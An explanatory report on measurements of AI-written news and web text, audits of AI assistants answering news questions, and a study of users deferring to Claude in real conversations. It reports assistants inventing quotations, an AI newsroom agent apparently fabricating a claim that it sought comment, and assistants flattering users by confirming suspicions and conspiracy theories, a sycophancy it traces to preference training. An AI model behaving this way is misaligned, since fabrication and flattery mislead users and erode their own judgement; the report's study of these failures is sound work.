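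Some long-term effects would not appear in surveys of users. If feeds keep showing fewer posts from news organisations, local newspapers may lose readers and income and eventually close. Local residents would then have less reporting about, for example, their hospital, whichever feed they used and even if they had never joined a social network.

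## Measurements of AI-written text in newspapers and online

AI now writes some of the articles that online feeds rank. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2 percent of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1 percent.

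Russell and colleagues started from a list of 6,175 newspapers and kept those with a working news feed. This left a non-random sample of mainly local and regional papers.

### Which newspapers use AI

Pangram flagged 9.3 percent of articles in papers that print fewer than 100,000 copies, compared with 1.7 percent in larger ones. A minority of small papers that use AI heavily account for much of this difference, since the share at the median small paper was only about 3 percent. The rate also varied by owner, from above 15 percent at the newspaper chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media to below 1 percent at Hearst.

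Pangram flagged weather reports at the highest rate of any subject, and stories about war and crime at some of the lowest. It flagged 31 percent of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, compared with 8 percent of English articles. Machine translation doesn't seem to explain the difference, because when Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, Pangram became less likely to flag them.

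Newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI to write articles. Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different paper, and found that only seven disclosed it. Publishers have a reason not to disclose AI use, since readers tend to trust an article less if they learn that AI wrote it.

AI-written text is more common in national newspapers' opinion articles than in their news articles. In summer 2025 Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of opinion articles in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, but 0.7 percent of their news articles. Most of the flagged opinion articles were by guests, including senators and chief executives, and the papers' veteran columnists hardly used AI. Most of these articles mixed human and AI writing, so the guests may have used AI only to polish their own arguments. But the experiments on persuasion found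 that biased writing suggestions can also change a writer's views.

Russell and colleagues then checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found errors in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. One article claimed that 52 percent of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, when the true figure was 19 percent. Another quoted officials at a public meeting, but most of the quotations did not appear in the transcript.

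AI may not have caused the whole difference, because small papers use more AI and may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes. Still, readers of the AI-generated articles were much more likely to encounter an error, and few would have known that AI was involved.

### How a detector works and how often it is wrong

Pangram is a language model trained to recognise AI writing. It divides a text into segments, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one, and combines the results into a score and a label. Other detectors, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable the text is to a language model, because AI writing tends to be more predictable than human writing. Both methods recognise a style, so they can mistake human writing in that style for AI writing and miss AI writing that disguises it.

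A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. If Pangram's were 5 percent, about half of the articles behind the 9 percent finding would be false alarms. The company reports a rate of 0.001 percent for news, and an outside test by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found 0.08 percent. When Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone had access to ChatGPT, it flagged five, or 0.1 percent. At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged newspaper articles would be false alarms.

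Where AI-written text is rare, the same error rate makes a larger share of the flags wrong. Pangram flagged 0.55 percent of news articles in the *Washington Post*, and nearly a fifth of those flags could be mistakes.

Some of the audit's authors work for Pangram, including its chief executive, Max Spero. The company benefits if people believe that AI writing is common and that Pangram can detect it, so independent checks are important. GPTZero, a competing detector, agreed with 98 percent of the "human-written" labels it was tested on but only 78 percent of the "AI-generated" ones. Russell and colleagues also compared older and newer articles by ten reporters who had been flagged several times. Pangram flagged almost nothing they wrote before ChatGPT and 40 percent of what they published in 2025, so it had not simply mistaken their usual style for AI writing.

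A detector can give a good estimate of the share of AI-written text across thousands of articles and still be wrong about one person's writing. Some writers may also be wrongly flagged more often than others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an older detector flagged 1.9 percent of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of other posts.

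Russell and colleagues have since added articles up to 12 June 2026 to the audit and rescored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, according to the project's changelog, AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025). The announcement did not include a new overall share, so the 9 percent figure still describes summer 2025.

### The wider web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use to train language models. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

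AI text is least common on the most central sites, meaning those that other important sites link to. In the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and the *Financial Times*, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text. In the least central group, made up largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5 percent did. If people mostly visit central sites, AI text makes up a smaller share of what they read than of the web as a whole.

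The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, arrived at a much lower figure. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) flagged 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8 percent for pages entirely in English. Both teams used the same archive and a free version of Pangram.

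One reason is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' mistakes and Pew did not. Suppose a detector flags a share q of all pages. It wrongly flags a share f of human-written pages and correctly flags a share s of AI-written ones. The true share of AI-written pages is then

(q − f) / (s − f)

Pew Research Center found that the free detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests that its false positive rate, f, is about 0.01. If the detector flags 10 percent of pages today and detects 90 percent of AI-written pages, the true share of AI-written pages is about 10 percent. If it detects only 50 percent of them, the true share is about 18 percent. Visokay and colleagues use a more complex version of this correction, with different error rates for different kinds of page.

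To get from 10 percent to 33 percent, the detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI-written pages, so the correction is probably not the whole explanation. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with less than 500 characters of usable text, about two-fifths of the archive, and these may contain little AI writing. The two studies agree much better about where AI text appears:

| Type of web address | Bestvater and colleagues, share flagged in 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, estimated share in August 2026 |
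|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Both studies count old pages as well as new ones. Among pages that Bestvater and colleagues could date to after ChatGPT's release, 35 percent showed signs of AI, though few pages carry a date. The marketing agency Graphite, in an analysis published in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), looked only at newly published articles, blog posts and lists. AI wrote most of the text in about half of them, and that share has hardly changed since early 2025. AI text can still spread across the web, because AI-written pages accumulate and Graphite didn't count other kinds of page, such as product descriptions.

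### What people see on social media

Pangram analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension scrolled past over two months. This measures what people see, whereas a page in an archive may have no readers. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that AI had written 41 percent of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words and a quarter of the long articles on X, and had helped with another 23 percent of those articles. AI was less common in short and casual writing, and The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that people wrote 98 percent of Reddit replies.

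Spero told 404 Media that the real figures are probably higher, because people who install a detector try to avoid AI content. That may be right, but such people could also work in technology and follow accounts that use AI heavily, which would push the measured figures up. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 looked no more machine-written than those from 2021 and 2022, but its main detector often missed AI-written comments.

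Detecting AI-generated pictures and videos requires different methods from detecting AI-written text. A June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics found AI-generated content in about a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok (cited in Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, *Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

### Changes in human language

Bestvater and colleagues found that words AI favours, such as "delve" and "testament", more than doubled in frequency on recent web pages between 2023 and 2026. Dashes used to break up a sentence became about twice as frequent.

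*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates AI use from the frequency of words typical of AI-written text. In simulations where the true share of AI-assisted papers was known, its estimates were within two percentage points of that share. Before 2023, researchers in countries where English is not the native language used these words much less than researchers in English-speaking countries. By 2025, the two groups used them almost equally often.

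People may be adopting AI's vocabulary, or they may be publishing more text that AI wrote. These are hard to tell apart in written text. Unscripted speech is a better test because speakers have to come up with the words themselves.

Even a real change in vocabulary would be weak evidence that people are losing influence. A scientist who writes "delve" because an assistant suggested it can still choose what to study, and help with English may mean her work is judged more fairly. It would be more worrying if people's opinions converged along with their words, as the lock-in hypothesis predicts.

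### What newsrooms use AI for

Many uses of AI produce no machine-written prose for a detector to find. Publishers use it to transcribe recordings, tag articles and recommend stories, according to Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc*. Daily Maverick's *When AI breaks the news*, an opinion article by two media-development leaders, argues that AI especially helps small newsrooms in poorer countries, which can use it to translate stories into local languages and search large sets of documents. OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI* describes agents at the *Daily Beast* that look for opportunities in the company's data and recommend next steps to staff. OpenAI has an interest in praising the underlying technology because it sells it. Russell and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 journalists in which over half used AI for editing and about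 a third used it to generate text.

In late 2023, THE CITY, a local newsroom in New York, began using AI to identify which places four years of its articles were about. According to the Online News Association's *Case Study*, the newsroom wanted to find patterns in its coverage and help readers navigate it. An editor could use the results to notice that nobody had reported from a neighbourhood for months and send someone there. The project was a finalist for an Online Journalism Award in 2024, but this does not measure what readers learned from it.

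The Dissent, a website covering San Francisco, gave AI a much larger role. It called itself "an AI newsroom" and listed AI agents as its staff, with names and biographies. Truthout's *We’re Already Living Through Journalism’s Dystopian Future* (2026) is a hostile account from a publication that blames AI summaries for its own loss of readers, but it draws on reporting by two San Francisco news organisations. Mission Local found that The Dissent relied heavily on summarising articles by human journalists. The *San Francisco Standard* reported that an agent once followed up a tip on Reddit and broke the news that a business was closing, though its claim to have asked the owner for comment was apparently made up.

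The Dissent had a human founder, and its agents still depended on people to find most of the news. If those people lost their jobs, the agents would have much less to summarise. The case is therefore better evidence of AI taking over the production of a news site than of AI replacing reporting.

### Typing, choosing, checking and asking

Democratic control depends more on who decides to investigate a hospital, asks its managers about deaths there, and checks their answers than on who writes the article. If a reporter did all three and let AI write the article, a detector would flag it even though she had determined everything important about it. If an AI assistant chose the subject and she wrote the article herself, the detector would find nothing, as with the list of films taken from ChatGPT.

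The shares of AI text measure AI's role in producing the wording. Visokay and colleagues combine AI writing with AI editing, so a page where AI only revised a person's prose can count towards their 24 percent. The newspaper audit separates mixed articles from fully AI-generated ones, but it can't show which parts of the work the reporter did.

The 41 articles with errors in the audit show that checks often failed, but not whether a person, a machine or nobody had checked them.

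The evidence about who contacts sources is only indirect. Russell and colleagues found that 76 percent of flagged articles with at least one quotation longer than 50 words included a quotation that a person had apparently written or spoken. So the articles often contain people's own words, but the reporter may have copied them from a press release, and AI may have selected them. AI text can also come from the sources themselves. About 3 percent of the human-written articles whose quotations the team could test contained one that looked machine-written, perhaps because an official had used AI to draft a statement.

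None of these studies measures who chooses which stories to cover, and that may be the most important decision for public control. If an editor lets software pick subjects that attract readers, coverage of a local hospital may disappear even though people write every article. Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters keep a record of how they use AI. If newspapers let researchers study such records, they could find out how often a person thought of the story and how often a person called the hospital.

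## Measurements of AI assistants and search summaries as a source of news

Even when a person chooses, reports and writes a story, an AI system may now determine which parts of it a reader sees. If someone asks an assistant why deaths rose at her hospital, it assembles a new text in seconds from other people's articles. She may never read the newspaper that paid a reporter to find out.

### How an assistant answers a news question

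When an AI assistant searches the web to answer a question, its software usually turns the question into search queries, collects pages and picks out passages that seem relevant. The language model then writes an answer from those passages and from what it retained from training, and the software attaches links to some of the sources. AI summaries in search engines work in much the same way, except that the search company also decides which searches get a summary.

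Readers and editors used to make many of these choices. A reader picked a newspaper whose reputation she knew, and its editor decided which fact to put first and what to leave out. An assistant may take two sentences from a 2,000-word essay, or only its meaning. Fang argues in *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI* that this amounts to editorial agency.

An AI product's choice of sources can change what its answer means. In October 2026, researchers for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI products. When they asked who was winning a race, all seven commonly cited betting markets such as Polymarket, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Betting odds reflect what gamblers expect to happen, unlike polls, which measure how voters say they intend to vote.

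Some assistants will also choose candidates for voters. NPR reporters posed as New York voters and asked five assistants whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but when the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, all except Gemini produced a list of candidates to match their politics.

AI assistants can make mistakes at any step in answering a question. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked assistants how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that Gemini took a running total of 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals and answered 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the total ran to 1 August, so the answer wrongly included that day's arrivals.

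### Who uses AI for news

The Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report 2026*. Ten percent used an AI assistant for news at least weekly, up from 7 percent a year earlier, according to the chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1 percent called AI assistants their main source of news. Press Gazette reports that use did not rise in Britain or the United States.

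The survey covered standalone assistants, so its figures leave out people who only read AI summaries above search results. Other surveys give higher numbers. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator.

Among the most intensive news consumers, 18 percent used an AI assistant for news each week, compared with 7 percent of people who get news once a day. Most current users therefore probably have other sources to compare an answer with. That could change as today's young people grow older, since 17 percent of the youngest group used assistants for news, compared with 5 percent of the oldest.

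Twenty percent of people trusted news from AI assistants, compared with 37 percent who trusted most news most of the time. Trust in news from assistants was higher among users (44 percent) than non-users (17 percent). People may come to trust assistants by using them, or those who already trusted them may have been more likely to try them. A single survey can't show which explanation is right.

Asking a follow-up question about a story was the most common use, reported by 42 percent of users. A third asked an assistant to judge how reliable a news source was. The assistant affects which sources these readers believe as well as what they learn from them.

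### The European broadcasters' audit

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out one of the largest audits of AI answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants. They took the questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and did not try to trick the assistants. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

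The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. An accuracy problem, for example, counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Significant problems were most common in sourcing, where they affected 31 percent of answers, usually because the source did not support the claim or the answer gave no source. Twenty percent had significant problems with accuracy, and 14 percent lacked important context.

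| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Quotations, in answers that had them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% |

Gemini's poor sourcing accounts for much of the overall share of answers with a significant problem, which falls to about 34 percent when Gemini is excluded. But Gemini was no worse than the others on accuracy, since all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent of their answers.

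Many mistakes came from old information. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Perplexity made up two quotations and altered a third when asked about a strike by Birmingham refuse collectors. Gemini told Finnish and Portuguese broadcasters that no NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, and suggested to the Finns that they were thinking of a science fiction film.

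Questions about changing events were the hardest. 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A question about a rise in deaths at a hospital is more like the earthquake question, because the figures change and early reports may conflict.

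### Weaknesses of the audit and attempts to repeat it

The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible, which few readers would do. They also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to keep AI companies out, so the assistants had better access to their journalism than usual. The raters worked for organisations that compete with assistants for audiences, and the audit's foreword calls on regulators to act. The raters could not see the assistants' names, so they could not favour one over another, but they could still have judged all of them harshly.

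A more serious limitation is that nobody rated ordinary news articles or search results by the same criteria. The error rate that Russell and colleagues found in human-written newspaper articles is only a rough comparison because they used a different standard.

The BBC's results offer some evidence that AI assistants' answers are improving. The share with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent in mid-2025, although the BBC had tested some paid versions of the assistants in the first round. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

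In January 2026 a Polish organisation that measures newspaper readership presented a smaller version of the audit. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that the organisation put 60 questions to each of three assistants and found a significant problem in 46 percent of the answers. The rate was 33 percent for topics from national newspapers and 44 percent for those from local ones. This fits the expectation that assistants know less about local matters, but with so few questions the difference could be due to chance.

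### Why error rates differ so much

Two audits checked chatbot answers about the American midterm elections of November 2026. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found factual errors in almost 40 percent of answers, while IFPG found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the news agency AFP reported Forum AI's result without saying how many questions the company had asked or how it had scored the answers.

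IFPG's error rate depends on what counts as an error, and rises to 10.9 percent if misleading claims are included along with clear errors. On questions about how to vote, 13.9 percent of answers were outdated or inaccurate. The rate varied even more between assistants. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of these questions, and ChatGPT to a tenth. Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of the test through a programming interface where some safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that the ordinary website gave comparable results.

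Even rare errors can do harm if they concern deadlines. In Forum AI's test, one version of Gemini gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, but the deadline was a week earlier.

AI assistants seem to answer news questions more accurately with better settings. *NewsBench* (2026) tested four leading models on 3,135 news questions, with web search, extended reasoning and an instruction to admit uncertainty. ChatGPT did best, with 91.1 percent of its answers passing the test of factual accuracy. Free assistants would probably give less careful answers.

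A link to a source is weak evidence that an AI assistant's news summary is accurate. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, spent a month asking seven assistants for the day's five most important events in Québec, with a link for each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, the assistants gave him 839 links, and 311 of them led to an actual article. The assistant's summary fully matched the article in only 142 of those cases.

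Assistants that cite sources more often are not reliably more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 gave links in 98 percent of answers and was right in 85 percent, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave links in 85 percent and was right in 94 percent. The study covered only six models, too few to rule out a modest relationship between citing sources and accuracy, but links alone are not a good reason to trust an answer.

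### Fewer visits to publishers

An AI summary can keep readers from visiting a publisher's site even when it is accurate. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the Google searches of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Google doesn't choose at random which searches get a summary, so some of the difference may come from the questions. For example, a simple factual question may not need a click even without a summary.

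Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to figures Fang cites from another Reuters Institute publication. News executives expected it to fall by a further 43 percent over three years.

Surveys of readers are harder to interpret. In 27 markets, 4 percent of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often clicked through from an assistant to a news source, compared with 19 percent for search engines. Most of this gap exists because only 9 percent used assistants for news. Among those users, a little under half said they always or often clicked through. By contrast, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links. Both figures depend on users remembering their behavior and reporting it honestly.

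In May 2026 Google announced that its search engine would answer questions directly more often. In Truthout's own tests, described in *Google’s New AI-Fueled Search Bar Threatens to Further Upend Journalism Industry*, advertisements, videos and discussions usually followed the AI summary, and ordinary links got little space. Google's separate AI Mode removed the list of links.

Three months later, Truthout, a progressive American news site that relies on donations, reported that its readership from Google was 54 percent lower than a year earlier. Google had supplied 27 percent of its traffic, so it lost about 15 percent of all its readers. It expected to lose roughly $500,000 in online revenue over the following year.

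These figures come from one outlet, Truthout, which campaigns against Google's changes. Public interest in the subjects it covers may also have changed since the previous year. Other outlets may have lost fewer readers, especially those that mainly cover breaking news, because Google restricts AI summaries for searches about the latest events. Platforms can also hurt publishers without AI. Facebook once supplied more than 40 percent of Truthout's traffic and now supplies less than 3 percent, largely because the company changed its ranking algorithm in 2018.

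### How lost visits could make assistants worse

In *Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"*, Gorchinskaya describes how publishers' loss of readers could eventually harm AI assistants. If people get answers without visiting publishers, the publishers earn less from advertisements, subscriptions and donations. They then employ fewer reporters, who find out less, so assistants have fewer reliable reports to search. Governments, companies and campaigners who want to persuade people will go on publishing for free, and their share of what the assistants find will grow.

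The evidence is strongest for the first step. For the second, Truthout's loss of income is one publisher's forecast. The third is even harder to establish because newspapers were closing and laying off reporters long before AI summaries existed, so a researcher would have to separate the effect of AI from that of the long decline in advertising.

There is indirect evidence for the last step. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, the models gave fewer links and less accurate answers in Hindi. The researchers suggest that both problems arose because the search found too little relevant material, though the models may also handle Hindi less well. In IFPG's test, assistants tended to cite less trustworthy sites when asked about attacks on a candidate.

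AI-written pages are so far a small share of the sources that AI search products cite. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined four of these products on the environment, health and politics. The share of citations that led to AI-generated material ranged from 1.1 percent for Perplexity on politics to 7.6 percent for Copilot on health.

When good material is missing, an assistant will usually answer anyway. The assistants in the EBU and BBC audit refused to answer only 0.5 percent of questions, down from 3 percent in the BBC's earlier test. When asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, relying on a BBC article from 2006. If a town's newspaper closed, an assistant might confidently describe the town's hospital using an equally old article.

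Companies that make AI products have a reason to prevent this, because those products need current news. Gorchinskaya quotes Nick Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, who expects AI companies to pay for real-time information even though they no longer want to pay for training data. But she observes that such deals tend to go to the largest publishers. A company that paid for local reporting would also improve what its competitors could find on the open web, so each company has an incentive to let others pay.

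### Evidence that assistants inform people

Errors in AI answers matter less if people would have been no better informed without AI. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Some asked an assistant about political issues and others searched the web. Both groups improved about equally at telling true claims from false ones. This is stronger evidence about what people learn than any count of errors, but it concerns issues on which plenty of good information exists, so it is of little use for judging what people would learn about subjects without such information, such as a hospital that no reporter has visited.

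Assistants can also do better than search engines at handling propaganda. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested both with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the assistants mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the assistants. A reader who wants the more careful answer may therefore have to seek out an assistant instead of relying on the search summary.

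This success depends partly on journalists. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat and found that all of them relied heavily on fact-checking articles. If fact-checkers lost their funding, assistants would have fewer sources for debunking new falsehoods.

Full Fact asked five AI assistants 22 questions every day for ten weeks in summer 2026. The answers were usually right, and the assistants resisted well-established misinformation. But the same assistant could give different answers to the same question on different days. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

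Fang goes further and argues that AI could serve people whom news organisations have neglected. Millions of people can download a town's budget or a public health study, but few can understand what they download. An assistant can explain such a document in plain words, translate it and relate it to a person's situation. She adds that AI could make it affordable to cover subjects and languages that newsrooms have never had the staff for. As an example of a more ambitious newsroom, she cites *iTromsø*, a Norwegian newspaper with 25 editorial staff. It used statistical methods to study whether Airbnb rentals push up house prices, and reported the uncertainty in its findings.

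Readers already use assistants in some of these ways. Among people who use them for news, 30 percent do so to make stories easier to understand, and a third do so for translation. Asking an assistant to evaluate a source is especially popular in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak. An assistant that draws on foreign reporting could give readers there news that their own newspapers can't print, provided nobody has steered its answers.

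So far, assistants mostly reach people whom news organisations already serve. Only 7 percent of people with little interest in news use one for news each week, compared with 19 percent of those who are extremely interested. An assistant could explain a hospital's accounts to someone who has never bought a newspaper, but only if she thinks to ask and the hospital has published them.

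## Records of how people defer to AI assistants in real conversations

People also ask AI assistants for things they never got from a newspaper, such as a verdict on a quarrel or the exact words for a difficult message. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that such requests lead people to give up their own judgement. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, and two others co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

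### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues study situational disempowerment, which can affect a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They illustrate it with someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest.

In what Sharma and colleagues call reality distortion, an assistant might lead a user to believe that a piece of land is degraded scrub when it is really a forest with endangered species. In value judgement distortion, she knows the facts, but the conversation pressures her, without her noticing, into believing that economic needs should come before the environment. In action distortion, she knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but is short of time and asks the assistant to write her comment to the planners. If she sends a comment that doesn't express her position, her action no longer fits her values. An assistant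 could also disempower her by pushing her towards protecting the forest, for instance by inventing an endangered species.

Taking advice or losing a skill does not in itself disempower someone. Sailors who navigate by satellite and forget how to use the stars still get where they want to go. By the same reasoning, the driver in Oberman's model of reliance, who can no longer work out her own route, would be disempowered only if the directions stopped getting her where she wants to go.

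A transcript shows what the resident asked and what the assistant wrote, but seldom what she valued beforehand or did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and explains her illness to her, and so could disempower her even if he always acts in her interest. They counted actual disempowerment only when the conversation showed signs of it, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

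### Rating conversations without reading them

To protect users' privacy, the researchers used Clio, a tool that has language models read the conversations and shows researchers only statistics and summaries. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild reality distortion potential, and confirming a delusion as severe.

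The larger model also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. It then described the behaviour in each conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group.

The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. This test is lenient because it counts the model as correct when it rates a moderate conversation as severe, and the study's main figures depend on telling the two apart. Severe cases are so rare that even a small rate of false alarms could account for many of the conversations rated severe. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture, not precise rates.

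### How often it happened, and on what subjects

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000 such conversations daily, and the measured rate of 0.076 percent would mean 76,000. The number of people harmed could be smaller, because one person can have many such conversations and some of them may do no damage. Rates probably differ between assistants, which behave differently and attract different users.

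Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048 percent of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720), and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent (about 270). Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Others had adopted conspiracy theories and acted on them, for example by ending relationships, and most of these users still believed the theories. The study found no signs of actual value judgement distortion. These figures are probably too low, because people rarely return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong, and the researchers did not track users across conversations.

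The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. The rate was about 5 percent for conversations about health and for those about society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. The overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for people who use an assistant to think about politics or their own lives.

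Reality distortion usually began when a user asked the assistant to confirm a suspicion, and seldom with something the assistant made up. The assistant agreed, in words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user built a larger theory on the answer. In conversations about values, users asked who was right, and Claude called their partners "toxic", divided blame by percentages or passed judgement on public figures. Users rarely objected. Friends also call people's partners toxic, however, and the study did not compare Claude's answers with human advice.

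### A rise with no clear cause

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and new models alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. For instance, if better models gave programmers fewer reasons to complain, personal conversations would make up more of the rated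 sample even if Claude's overall use hadn't changed.

### Approval and sycophancy

For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general. Approval was well below average when there were signs that someone had actually acted against their values, but above average when someone had adopted a false belief. A person who loses a friend over a message the AI drafted has a reason to distrust the next draft, but someone who is wrong about a conspiracy usually doesn't know that anything went wrong, and so can't warn the developer.

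Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings. Typically, they train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which of several answers people would prefer, and then adjust the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer to hear that they are right, this training can make the assistant sycophantic, putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy.

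According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training makes a model more sycophantic if sycophantic answers are more common among its highest-scoring answers than among all the answers it might give. Suppose a user wrongly insists that deaths at her hospital have fallen. If 30 percent of the model's possible answers agree with her, but 50 percent of the highest-scoring ones do, training will push the model towards agreeing with her.

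Human ratings seem to favour agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. It also describes a study of moral conflicts in which 11 models took whichever side the user took in 48 percent of cases. Two neighbours in a dispute could consult the same assistant and both feel vindicated. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models for users' well-being, reports that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering.

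Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models rewards disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. If the model strongly favoured disempowering replies, their share among the selected replies would have grown with the size of the set, but it hardly changed in either direction. The preference model therefore neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such replies, although users appear to like them.

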